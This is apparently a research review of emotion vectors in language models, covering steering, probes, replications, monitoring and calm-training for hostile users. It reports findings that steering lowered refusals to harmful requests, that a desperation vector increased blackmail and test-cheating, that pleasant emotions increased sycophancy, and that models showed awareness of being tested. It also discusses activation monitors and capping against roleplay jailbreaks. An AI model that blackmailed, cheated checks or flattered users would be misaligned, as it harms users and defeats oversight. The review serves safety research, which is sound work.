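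Raising arousal at strength 0.30 cut Llama's refusals on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 86.5% to 59.5%. Lowering arousal made it refuse more, including on harmless questions. Steering along nine random directions had almost no effect. The largest drops in refusals, such as a fall to about 5% at strength 0.45, are less trustworthy because 29 to 71% of the arousal-steered outputs at that strength were abnormal. The Qwen3 models needed about seven times the strength for comparable shifts.

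Single emotions gave a different picture. The table shows how often Llama refused the HarmBench requests, starting from 86.5% without steering.

| Strength | Anger added | Joy added | Excitement added | Arousal lowered | Arousal raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 93.5% | 91.5% | 90.5% | 90.0% | 82.5% |
| 0.30 | 97.5% | 95.5% | 93.8% | about 94% | 59.5% |

Sun and colleagues say this is expected because each emotion mixes valence and arousal. That could explain the result for anger, whose unpleasantness could outweigh its high arousal, but it doesn't explain the result for excitement. Llama rated excitement 0.87 for valence and 0.93 for arousal, the highest arousal of all 27 words. If raising arousal reduces refusals, adding excitement should reduce them too, unless its pleasantness strongly increases them. But adding excitement increased refusals, as did adding fear, disgust and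 sadness.

A likelier explanation lies in how the researchers built the vectors. Every emotion vector contains whatever separates emotional text in general from neutral text. Call that shared part $c$ and the part specific to emotion $e$ $d_e$:

$$v_e = c + d_e, \qquad c = \frac{1}{27}\sum_{e'} v_{e'}$$

The researchers subtracted $c$ before they looked for the two axes, so the axes come only from the differences between emotions. Steering with a single emotion also adds $c$. If $c$ makes refusals more likely, every emotion will seem to do so, and the result for anger isn't specific to anger. Steering with $c$ alone and with $d_{\text{anger}}$ alone would settle this with fairly little compute.

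Lowering arousal made Llama less sycophantic, which seems to conflict with the finding that Claude became more sycophantic when steered toward "calm". Sun and colleagues tested Llama on multiple-choice questions in which the user first states an opinion. On political questions, Llama agreed with the user 78% of the time without steering, 61% with arousal lowered at strength 0.30, and 84% with arousal raised.

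Valence may explain part of the difference. "Calm" is pleasant as well as unexcited, and the vectors that made Claude more sycophantic were all for pleasant emotions. Lowering valence in Llama reduced agreement from 78% to 47%, a larger effect than arousal had. But on another set of questions, raising valence also reduced agreement, from 97% to 85%, so valence can't fully explain the difference. Choosing the answer that matches a user's politics is also rather different from encouraging someone's delusion.

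Sun and colleagues argue that the valence and arousal axes control behaviour more consistently than single emotions do. For sycophancy, they write that the strongest single emotion, disgust, lowered agreement by 11 points. But their results show a fall of 21 points for fear at the same strength. That is more than the 17 points for arousal, but less than the 31 for valence. Subtracting anger at strength 0.30 had very little effect, lowering agreement from 78.2% to 74.4%.

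### Changing the feeling or changing the first word

Sun and colleagues propose that arousal steering acts on particular words, an effect they call lexical mediation. Steering may therefore work without anything that resembles a change of mood. Llama's refusals usually begin with "I can't", and its helpful answers often begin with "Here" or "Yes". The output weights for these groups of words lie in different regions of the valence-arousal plane, so steering along these axes directly makes some openings more likely than others.

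To test this, they recorded the scores for 21 such words at the start of each reply and held them fixed for every later word. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while fixing the scores of 21 random words changed nothing. This shows that Llama needs these words to refuse, which isn't very surprising. "Can't" normally comes second, after "I", so holding it at its first-word score makes Llama less likely to write "I can't".

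The test is less informative about steering. Lowering arousal at strength 0.10 raised refusals by 3.5 points (from 86.5% to 90.0%) when the words weren't fixed, and by 18 points (from 26.0% to 44.0%) when they were. The steering effect grew when the words were fixed, although Sun and colleagues say it collapses. The recorded scores may already have included the effect of steering, so this doesn't refute lexical mediation either. Fixing the words at their unsteered scores during a steered reply would be a fairer test.

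Lexical mediation is a concern for research on hostile users because a steering vector could make a model favour one word without making the rest of its reply kinder or harsher. For example, it could change the gap between "Sorry", a typical refusal word, and "Sure", so that gap may be a poor measure of how apologetic a reply is.

Instead of steering, Sun and colleagues put unpleasant sentences such as "Your friend Bob is dead." in front of requests. All 15 sentences moved Llama's activations towards low valence and low arousal, and the one with the largest shift increased refusals by 30%. Most of the sentences are sad, and none is an insult. Insults are unpleasant but agitated, so they might well move the activations towards high arousal instead. Repeating the experiment with insults would be easy.

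### Neurons and attention heads for angry text

Steering changes the whole residual stream and doesn't show which parts of the model normally produce angry wording. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for these parts in Llama 3.2 3B and repeated the work in Qwen2.5 7B.

They wrote 480 short accounts of everyday events, such as a successful brainstorming session at work, and told the model to reply to each one six times, with a different emotion each time. For each event, they subtracted the average activation over the six replies from the activation for each reply, which removes the content of the event and leaves the emotion. They then averaged the results for each emotion over all events to get a direction $v_e$.

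Their steering strength looks large but isn't. They added the direction, scaled to length 1, multiplied by 8 times the root mean square (RMS) of the activation vector $h$. For a vector with $d$ numbers, the RMS is its length divided by $\sqrt d$. Llama 3.2 3B has $d = 3072$, so each push is

$$\frac{8\,\text{RMS}(h)}{\|h\|} = \frac{8}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx 0.14$$

of the vector's length. That is close to the largest doses in the blackmail test, although Wang and colleagues applied it in ten successive layers, and only at the last token before the reply.

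To find the neurons behind an emotion, they multiplied each MLP neuron's activation by the component of its output along the emotion's direction, $v_e$. For example, a neuron with an activation of 3 and an output component of 0.5 along the anger direction contributes 1.5. They found the important attention heads by switching them off one at a time and measuring how much the activation along $v_e$ fell.

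In Llama, removing the two to four top-ranked neurons per layer sharply reduced the emotion score, and removing more had little further effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that a few neurons dominate. But the score is the activation's position along the directions they had used to choose the neurons, so removing those neurons was almost bound to lower it. We can't tell from the ablations whether the text became less angry.

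The same pattern does not appear clearly in Qwen. Removing the top two neurons per layer lowered the anger score only 12% as much as removing 512 did. Removing one random attention head per layer lowered the score slightly more than removing the top-ranked anger head (129 against 119), although the top-ranked heads had a larger effect than random ones when more were removed.

The enhancement experiments are stronger evidence because they evaluated the model's replies. Wang and colleagues combined the top-ranked neurons and attention heads from all layers into a "circuit" for each emotion, then added the activation pattern typical of that emotion to only those neurons and heads. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the style of the reply matched the emotion.

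| How they tried to produce anger | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Told the model to reply in anger | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Steered the residual stream | 93.3% | 0.6% |
| Changed the anger circuit | 98.1% | 18.3% (at double strength) |

Across all six emotions, changing the circuit worked 99.65% of the time in Llama. The circuits for different emotions shared few neurons (an average overlap of 0.06, where 1 is complete overlap) but many attention heads (0.45). Switching off the heads that help produce anger could therefore also weaken other emotions, and the model might lose some warmth along with its hostility.

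Wang and colleagues attribute Qwen's resistance to anger to safety training that blocks negative emotions. That can't be quite right as it stands, because Qwen replied angrily 96% of the time when told to, and its disgust circuit worked every time. Perhaps safety training blocks anger that nobody asked for, or a method developed on Llama targets the wrong parts of Qwen.

A model can write in an angry style without being hostile towards the user. *SEDATE* (2026) targets aggression more directly. It identifies neurons tied to aggression in several languages, keeps those the languages share, and steers along the average activation on non-aggressive text minus the average on aggressive text. Aggression is closer to escalation than anger is, but a text can be aggressive towards someone other than the reader.

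Qwen's results also suggest that the effect of steering depends on what the user has written. Changing the anger circuit produced an angry reply to 39.4% of the negative events, about five times the rate for neutral (8.1%) and positive (7.5%) ones. Insults might also make steering more effective, in which case tests with friendly users would underestimate how much a small amount of steering towards anger changes replies to hostile users.

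## How reliable are these probes and interventions across prompts and models?

Many of the most detailed results on emotion vectors come from one company's study of one closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, but they can repeat the method on open models. Two replications in 2026 found much the same arrangement of emotions in other models, but neither tested how a model responds to a hostile user.

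### Replications of the emotion vectors

Both replications checked a claim about the geometry of the emotion vectors, meaning which vectors lie close together and along which axes they differ most. In Claude, the 171 vectors differ most along an axis that correlates with human ratings of valence (r = 0.81), and next most along one that correlates with ratings of arousal (r = 0.66).

Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, studied two small open chat models, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion, and the researchers used both sets of stories to extract vectors from each model. Hollowell extracted vectors from the base version of Gemma 2 27B using stories written by Claude.

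| Model | Author of the stories | Valence (r) | Arousal (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | Claude | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |

The comparison is biased toward the two small models because their figures come from whichever layer gave the best match, while those for Claude and Gemma 2 come from a single layer about two-thirds of the way through. The human ratings also came from different sources. Still, valence replicates well. Hollowell's 95% interval for valence runs from 0.54 to 0.85, so Gemma 2 and Claude may not differ on it.

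The results for arousal are less reliable. In both small models, arousal matched human ratings at least twice as well with Gemma's stories as with Apertus's, perhaps because Gemma wrote more intense scenes. Hollowell got a correlation of 0.67 but doesn't count arousal as replicated, because the result depended on using all 171 emotions and a late layer. With random sets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation fell to 0.43. This is a problem for research on hostility because anger and sadness are both unpleasant, and arousal is a large part of what separates them. A vector built from less intense stories might not distinguish an angry user from a sad one.

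The best layer also varies between models. In Apertus, the main axis was almost unrelated to valence until halfway through the model. In Gemma 4, valence was strongest before the halfway point, and with Apertus's stories it had nearly vanished from the main axis by layer 18 of 42. The emotions kept roughly the same arrangement as valence faded from that axis, so valence may still have been represented along other axes. A researcher who applied the two-thirds rule from Claude to other models could easily miss valence.

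Gemma 2 has a cluster of angry emotions much like Claude's, and it is one of the most stable clusters. But "contemptuous" and "scornful" are in that cluster in Claude and are grouped with "smug" and "suspicious" in Gemma 2. Cluster boundaries are unreliable, so this may not be a real difference between the models. If it is, a direction in Gemma 2 built from furious messages could detect shouting but miss a cold, sneering insult.

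Van der Ben and colleagues left steering to future work, and Hollowell excluded both steering and the assistant's role. The evidence for separate present-speaker and other-speaker vectors, and for the apology that followed steering with one of them, therefore still comes from the original study of Claude.

### Similar geometry, different behaviour

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compares 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, made up of the base and chat versions of six models. Jeong extracted vectors for 21 emotions, including "angry" and "hostile", and calculated the similarity of all 210 pairs in each model. Two models have the same emotion geometry if ranking the pairs by similarity gives the same order in both, even though their activations aren't directly comparable.

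The rankings correlated at 0.74 to 0.92 among the chat versions of five of the models. The exception was Gemma 3 1B, whose activations point in nearly the same direction regardless of the text, so comparing their angles reveals little.

Two of the five models differ greatly in how often they give in to pressure from a user. Jeong took ten factual questions that each model had answered correctly and had a user insist on a wrong answer for five turns. Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave in on 80% of the questions and Llama 3.2 3B on 20%. Yet the two models' emotion rankings correlated at 0.81, about average for the group. Jeong concludes that such differences in behaviour arise in later processing that uses the shared representation.

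That may be right, but Jeong didn't measure the emotion vectors during the arguments. Two models can relate anger to fear and joy in the same way even if anger becomes strongly active in only one of them when a user pushes back. A shared emotion geometry also wouldn't explain why some models in the repeated-abuse study ended conversations and others never did, but it wouldn't rule out an explanation based on emotion either. To test that explanation, researchers need to compare the models' activations during the abuse.

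### How extraction settings change the vectors

Two studies can both derive emotion vectors from generated stories but, with different settings, get unrelated results. Jeong tested this on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B by changing eight settings together, including the number of prompts, story length, layer, token position and the subtracted baseline. The two versions of the emotion geometry correlated at only 0.02 in Mistral and 0.03 in Llama.

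Even rounding a model's weights changed the geometry. Researchers often store weights in 8 bits instead of 16 so that a large model fits on a cheaper graphics card. With everything else the same, the correlation between the 8-bit and 16-bit geometries was 0.22 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama.

The figures of 0.02 and 0.03 are somewhat uncertain because the paper describes one of the two versions as 16-bit in one place and 8-bit in another, so rounding may have contributed. Jeong also changed all eight settings at once, so we don't know which of them matter. The layer plausibly does, given how differently valence develops with depth in Apertus and Gemma 4.

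If one laboratory finds that a hostility vector controls replies and another doesn't, the discrepancy may come from their settings or how they built the vector, rather than from differences between the models. Both laboratories should publish every setting and repeat the main test with several reasonable versions of the vector.

### Emotion or situation?

A vector can be stable across prompts and models and still have the wrong label. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that emotion vectors may represent situations that people tend to describe in emotional terms, rather than the emotions themselves. On this account, the "desperate" vector represents an agent that is running out of options, and steering with it makes the model continue the text the way stories about such agents usually go.

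Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's published report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Steering with vectors for pleasant emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering with vectors for unpleasant ones made them less common. A vector for "perfectionist", which is a personality trait and not an emotion, had much the same effect as one for "paranoia". Peiris suggests that both vectors make the model represent a situation that calls for care.

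The vector for an angry other speaker might actually represent something like "employee facing an abusive customer". Text about that situation is full of apologies, so steering with the vector would produce apologies even if it didn't represent anger. A researcher could test this by putting the same insult into a customer complaint, a comedy roast and an argument between rival pirates. If the vector represents the other speaker's anger, it should be equally active in all three, provided the speakers really are all angry. If it represents the customer-service situation, it should be active mainly in the complaint.

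Peiris proposes experiments but reports no new ones, and one of the arguments is weak. Peiris reasons that if desperation caused Claude to cheat on programming tests, increasing it should have made Claude's text look desperate, which it didn't. But an internal state could change what a model does without changing how it writes. The situational account is still a serious alternative to the emotional one, and existing steering results fit both about equally well.

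### When garbled text looks like anger

Steering can also appear to work when it has failed. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) steered Llama 3 70B Instruct along directions from probes that separate joy from anger, using only the prompt "Write one sentence." They pushed the activations equally hard towards joy or anger at three layers, and three people rated the resulting 80 sentences from 1 to 10.

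| Steered towards | Tone (10 = very positive) | Coherence (10 = natural prose) | Recognisable English words | Expletives among those words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 7.29 | 8.45 | 99–100% | 0% |
| Anger | 1.08 | 2.43 | 46–53% | 41–43% |

The raters agreed that the anger sentences were very negative, but most were garbled profanity. Choi and Weber had already filtered out sentences with obvious defects, so the unfiltered text may have been worse. The ranges in the last two columns cover two versions of the method, a direct push and one that goes through "neutral" first. For anger, the second version produced slightly more real words but was no more coherent.

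One likely cause is that the push moved the activations outside the range that later layers normally process. Suppose the model's ordinary replies lie between 0 and 5 on a scale from angry to joyful, and an unsteered reply starts at 2. A push of 3 towards joy ends at 5, which is still within the range. The same push towards anger ends at −1, which the later layers may never have processed in training. Choi and Weber suggest that post-training may have shrunk the usable range on the negative side, which would be consistent with this explanation. They didn't include unsteered sentences or random directions, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the damage is specific to anger.

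Broken text can pass for escalation because many automatic scores respond to swear words. Let $g$ be the share of replies that are garbled, $H_g$ their average hostility score, and $H_c$ the average score of the coherent replies. The overall average is

$$\bar H = (1-g)\,H_c + g\,H_g$$

Stronger steering can raise the average hostility score without making coherent replies more hostile, because it can produce more garbled profanity, which may score high. For example, if coherent replies score 0.1 and garbled profanity scores 0.9, increasing the garbled share from 2% to 50% raises the average from about 0.12 to 0.50. Discarding the garbled replies also biases the result, since the remaining replies may be the ones that steering affected least. A study should report both the share of garbled replies and the hostility of the rest.

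Automatic measures of coherence also need careful interpretation. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) steered nine small models in several ways, including from neutral to hostile. A separate emotion classifier detected the intended change in 37 of 40 cases. Jeong also measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. When the steering strength increased from 0.005 to 0.05, perplexity rose 44-fold in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and 24-fold in Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct. Qwen also began mixing Chinese into its English, and steering it towards "hostile" produced the Chinese word for "invade", which an English-only hostility classifier could miss.

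In Gemma 3 1B Instruct, perplexity fell to 0.3 times its earlier value because the model repeated itself, and repetition is easy to predict. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, it fell further, to 0.2 times, yet Jeong describes that model's output as coherent. Researchers therefore can't use low perplexity to tell fluent text from repetitive text, and should also have people or another model read the replies.

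Steering doesn't always damage the text. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) reports that emotion became more noticeable as steering strength increased, for eight emotions including anger, in three chat models. But some emotions may disrupt text more than others. In the human ratings reported in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, the choice of emotion substantially affected how comprehensible the text was (partial eta squared of 0.35), though less than steering strength did.

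### Side effects and comparison with prompting

Even coherent replies can change in ways that a hostility score doesn't capture. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered for purposes such as reducing bias or false statements, then measured what else changed across 18 datasets. Their summary score is

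$$\text{side effects} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

where $y_d$ is the model's original score on dataset $d$, and $n$ is the number of datasets outside the intended target. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling out. If one score rises by 30 points, another falls by 30 and eight don't move, the average change is zero, but this formula gives 13.4 points.

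Steering had its largest side effects on social behaviours such as flattering users, claiming human traits and needlessly prolonging a conversation, which worsened by up to 76%. Steering against false statements also shifted the models' political answers by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. These substantial side effects appeared even though the researchers, by default, rejected any steering setting that noticeably changed next-word predictions on ordinary instructions.

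Siu and colleagues didn't steer emotions, so we can't use their figures to predict what a calm vector would do. But flattery and claims to human feelings could change in a reply to an angry user, and steering Claude towards calm did increase sycophancy.

Researchers should also compare steering with telling the model how to behave. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that prompting worked better than the other methods they tested for making models write about a chosen concept. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with steering for emotions and personality traits. Prompting was consistently effective but gave little control over intensity, while adding vectors gave finer control but slightly reduced quality. The difference in effectiveness can be much larger. Qwen2.5 7B nearly always replied angrily when Wang and colleagues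 told it to, but almost never when they steered its residual stream.

Prompting can help set the steering strength, but it can't replace steering as a test of mechanism because it doesn't reveal which activations matter. A researcher could ask the model to reply angrily, or give it real insults, then measure how far its activations move along the anger direction and steer no further than that. This keeps movement along that direction within the range the model reaches without steering, although the activations as a whole may still be unusual.

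### Variation between prompts

Average effects can hide large differences between prompts. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), one of the first systematic studies of this, found that the same vector worked well on some prompts, barely affected others and had the opposite of the intended effect on others still. Some vectors also stopped working reliably after reasonable changes to the instructions. The models tested are now old, but the same problem appears in later work on emotion. For example, Qwen's anger circuit worked far better after negative events.

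Suppose a calm vector lowers the hostility of replies to seven insults by 2 points each and raises it for three others by 2 points each. Average hostility falls by 0.8 points, even though the vector made three of the ten replies more hostile. Those three insults might have something in common, such as all being sarcastic or all being threats. Studies should therefore report the full distribution of effects and the share of prompts where the intervention had the opposite of its intended effect, along with the average.

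### Mistakes that probes and patching can hide

A probe may learn facts about its training examples that are unrelated to hostility. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks to measure this. A control task gives words arbitrary labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. For hostility, a researcher could sort the vocabulary into two random groups, label each message by the group of its last word, and train the same kind of probe on the model's activations at that word. If accuracy is 96% for hostility and 93% for the random groups, most of the hostility probe's success could come from memorising words. That explanation is much less likely if accuracy for the random groups is only 55%.

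A probe can also learn vocabulary instead of hostility when the labels are real. If every hostile training message contains "useless" or "idiot", the probe may classify "The old patch was useless, so thanks for this one" as hostile and miss "I've met toasters with better judgement". To measure how much of Gemma 2's emotion geometry comes from vocabulary, Hollowell averaged the model's fixed input vectors for each word, before any layer had processed them.

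| Match with human ratings | Fixed word vectors | After two-thirds of the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Much of the valence result can be obtained from individual words, but most of the arousal result can't. This is mildly encouraging for work on hostility, because the model's layers seem to add information about agitation that individual words don't provide. But the arousal result is also less stable than the valence result.

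The passages where a vector is most active can also be misleading. Hollowell found that 53% of the emotion vectors were most active on a number, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word. The "desperate" and "surprised" vectors were highly active on contractions such as "don't" and on a patent for a combustion engine. An alarm triggered by high anger activation on a single token could go off on almost any text, so averaging over a whole message is safer.

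Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described an illusion in which patching along a direction changes the output through a route that the model wasn't using. This can happen when the direction combines one part that differs between prompts but has no effect on the output with another part that affects the output but normally stays constant.

Suppose the activations are $(x, y)$. The first number is 2 for a hostile message and −2 for a neutral one, but no later layer uses it. The second number controls how sharp the reply is, and it is 0 for both messages. A researcher patches the neutral run into the hostile run along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$:

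$$(2,0) + \big[(-4,0)\cdot v\big]\,v = (2,0) - (2,2) = (0,-2)$$

The second number is now −2, so the reply becomes gentler. The researcher wrongly concludes that the model was using the user's hostility. Patching the whole vector reveals the mistake, because it gives $(-2, 0)$ and leaves the sharpness of the reply unchanged. The researcher should suspect this illusion when patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole vector at the same place. This is only a warning sign, though, because patching the whole vector can also carry over other differences that cancel a real effect.

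### Controls for an experiment on hostility

Any experiment that changes a model's activations during a hostile conversation needs the following controls.

| Control | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| Random directions of equal size | Any strong push might change the reply |
| Vectors for sadness, fear and disgust | The effect might come from negativity in general |
| Coherence scores at every strength | Garbled profanity might count as hostility |
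| Insults with new wording, from new writers | The vector might work only on the training examples |
| Conversations of several turns | A change in the first reply might not last, or might grow |

Random directions are easy to generate, so there is little reason to use only a few. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), pushes along four random directions barely changed the emotion in a speech model's voice, while pushes of the same size along emotion directions clearly changed it. But a direction that is no better than a random one will still beat all $n$ random directions with probability $1/(n+1)$, which is one in five with four random directions and one in a hundred with 99.

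Random directions are a weak control for an anger vector, because most of them have little to do with anything the model is computing. Vectors for other negative emotions are a stricter control. If a sadness vector changes replies to insults as much as an anger vector does, the effect isn't specific to anger. Researchers should compare the vectors at strengths that leave replies equally coherent, since steering by the same amount can make replies much less coherent in one direction than in another.

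The new insults should include sarcasm, threats and polite contempt, and some should come from real conversations. The researcher should use a separate set of insults to choose the layer and strength, because messages used for tuning no longer count as new in the final test.

A small effect on each reply can add up over several turns. If steering raises the chance of a hostile reply from 2% to 5%, the chance of at least one in five turns rises from about 10% to 23%, assuming the turns are independent. They probably aren't, because each reply becomes part of the text that the model processes next. To separate the effect of steering from that of earlier hostile replies, a researcher could steer only the first reply. If later replies are still more hostile than in an unsteered conversation, the earlier hostile text is enough to sustain the effect.

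## Can developers use these representations to keep replies calm?

Developers can do this to some extent. Researchers have fine-tuned one model so that it rarely expresses despair when users reject its work, and have kept two others closer to their usual manner by limiting their activations. Anthropic researchers have also proposed monitoring emotion vectors while a model is in use. But nobody seems to have tested whether limiting activations keeps replies calm when users insult the model, and the fine-tuning mainly addressed self-reproach rather than retaliation.

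### Watching for anger or desperation

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest running emotion probes while Claude works. If a vector such as "desperate" or "angry" became very active, the system could check the output more closely, pass the case to a person, or steer the model back towards calm.

The monitor would track the model's emotion, not the user's, which makes sense because a calm reply to a furious user needs no alarm. But Claude's anger vector was active in some refusals and not in its replies to insults, so an anger alarm might mostly go off when Claude is right to object. There is a better case for monitoring desperation, because steering with the desperation vector increased blackmail and cheating, sometimes with no sign of desperation in the text.

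Any alarm for a rare event also produces many false positives. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is about to turn hostile, and a probe catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 8\%$$

Even with eleven false alarms for every correct one, the system could reasonably respond to an alarm by having a second model reread the reply before sending it, but cutting off the user would be much harder to justify.

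Anthropic has become more interested in monitors that read activations, for reasons unrelated to rude users. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, so reading their output and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, although Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious in its *Technical primer* (2026), which describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers poorly understand.

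Anthropic also uses internal readings in safety tests before release. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript of Mythos 5.2, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for states such as awareness of being tested. A score of 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or the state isn't connected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the state to a concrete choice by the model. For test awareness, 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more.

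The same scale would suit anger, because it separates a representation that is only active from one that seems to affect the reply. But a judge infers this connection without an intervention to test it. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behaviour, and an anger score would have the same gap.

### Keeping activations near the usual assistant

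In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to hold the assistant's whole character steady instead of a single emotion. They had three open models answer 240 questions, both normally and in up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They defined the "Assistant Axis" as the average activation over the normal answers minus the average over answers in which the model fully played its role. A model's activations are high along this axis when it behaves as it usually does.

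This axis may matter for hostile replies, because when the researchers repeated the analysis with character traits, the main axis ran from traits such as "calm" and "methodical" to ones such as "bitter" and "flippant".

Ordinary steering pushes every activation by the same amount. Lu and colleagues' method, activation capping, acts only when the activation $h$ falls below a threshold $\tau$ along the axis $v$ (here scaled to length 1):

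$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

If $\tau$ is 3 and the activation lies at 1 along the axis, the formula adds $2v$ to bring it up to 3. It leaves an activation at 5 unchanged.

They applied capping to 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play someone who would help with a harmful request, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60%. Without capping, these prompts worked 65 to 89% of the time across the three models, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed with it. Capping didn't hurt scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence, and a few rose slightly.

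The researchers chose the layers and threshold using these same kinds of test, which probably makes the result look better than it is. They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of a collection of ordinary and role-played answers and say that a typical Assistant answer lies at about that point. This is puzzling because ordinary answers should lie above most role-played ones, so anyone copying the method should check which end the percentile is counted from.

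None of the four ability tests covers fiction either. Requests for a particular literary voice moved models away from the Assistant end, so a cap could make a model worse at writing a convincing villain.

Whether capping would help with an insulting user depends on how the reply goes wrong. A bitter or petty reply probably involves a drop along the axis, which the cap would correct. A grovelling apology might not involve a drop, because an assistant can grovel without leaving its usual character. In that case, the cap would have no effect.

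The kind of conversation also matters. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis while helping with code but drifted away when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. One message that led to drift accused the model of "still hedging". An insult about the model's inner life might therefore shift it more along this axis than swearing about a broken loop in the user's code.

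Any such drift might also be brief. The content of the user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77), but it barely predicted the change from the previous turn ($R^2$ of 0.10). In one conversation where Qwen was playing a dealer in inside information, a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to its default range. If insults work the same way, the model would return to that range when the user goes back to the task.

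### Training Gemma to cope with rejection

Distress is more persistent in Google's Gemma models. In *Gemma Needs Help*, researchers gave models tasks such as impossible number puzzles and then rejected every answer. Most rejections were neutral, but some were aggressive ("WRONG! This is pathetic."), disappointed or sarcastic. A judge model found the most negative line in each reply and scored it from 0 to 10.

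Gemma 3 27B's average negative-emotion score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations contained strong negative emotion (a score of 5 or more), compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Its most extreme replies broke down into capitals, apologies and rows of crying emojis.

Post-training seems to explain why Gemma expresses more distress than Qwen and OLMo. The base versions of all three models expressed similar amounts of distress when they continued the same half-written replies. Post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. From a neutral opening, the post-trained Gemma expressed strong frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base version and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

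Reassurance helped only partly. When the researchers told Gemma that it was naturally calm and added encouragement to each rejection, its average score in three-turn conversations fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more.

Those reassured conversations did provide calm replies to train on. The researchers kept the ones that scored 0 or 1, deleted the reassurance, and paired 280 of them with frustrated replies to the same puzzles. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. If $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ the original, $y_c$ the calm reply and $y_f$ the frustrated one, DPO minimises

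$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_0(y_c)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_f)}{\pi_0(y_f)}\right]\right)$$

where $\beta$ (0.1 in this case) controls how strongly training weighs the change from the original model. The loss falls as the calm reply becomes more likely relative to the frustrated one.

After one pass of training on the 280 pairs, the share of replies with strong negative emotion fell from 35% to 0.3% on average. It fell in every category, including ordinary questions and hostile tones, although the pairs contained only number puzzles. Gemma's scores on tests of mathematics, science, reasoning, common misconceptions and emotional intelligence didn't fall.

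Training Gemma on 650 calm replies, with no frustrated ones for contrast, did not make its replies less distressed, and one variant made them slightly more distressed. The researchers suspect that this training made replies longer and wordier, which left more room for emotional remarks. On the puzzles with varied tones, the average reply grew from 447 words to 836 or 1,074 depending on the variant, compared with 433 after DPO. The scoring would add to this effect because it counts only the worst line of each reply, and a longer reply has more lines that could score badly.

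This is the best result so far for keeping a model composed under pressure. But when an automated auditor tried to provoke several emotions, Gemma expressed more fear, depression and frustration than the other models, but not more anger. The training therefore mainly addressed negative emotion that the model directs at itself, and it is unclear how well it would work on a model that becomes angry at a hostile user.

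The retraining is also better at preventing distressed replies than at stopping the distress once it has started. When the researchers had the retrained model continue replies that were already extremely distressed, 38% of the continuations still scored 5 or more.

The "calm" examples aren't very calm. One with a score of 0 apologises repeatedly and says "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". Another thanks the user for their persistence. After training, the model's most frustrated reply to the eight-turn puzzles began "You are relentless, and I appreciate that!" Training on such examples could teach a model to flatter people who bully it. This is a real concern because steering Claude towards pleasant emotions made it more sycophantic, and none of the ability tests measured flattery.

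### Does training remove the anger or hide it?

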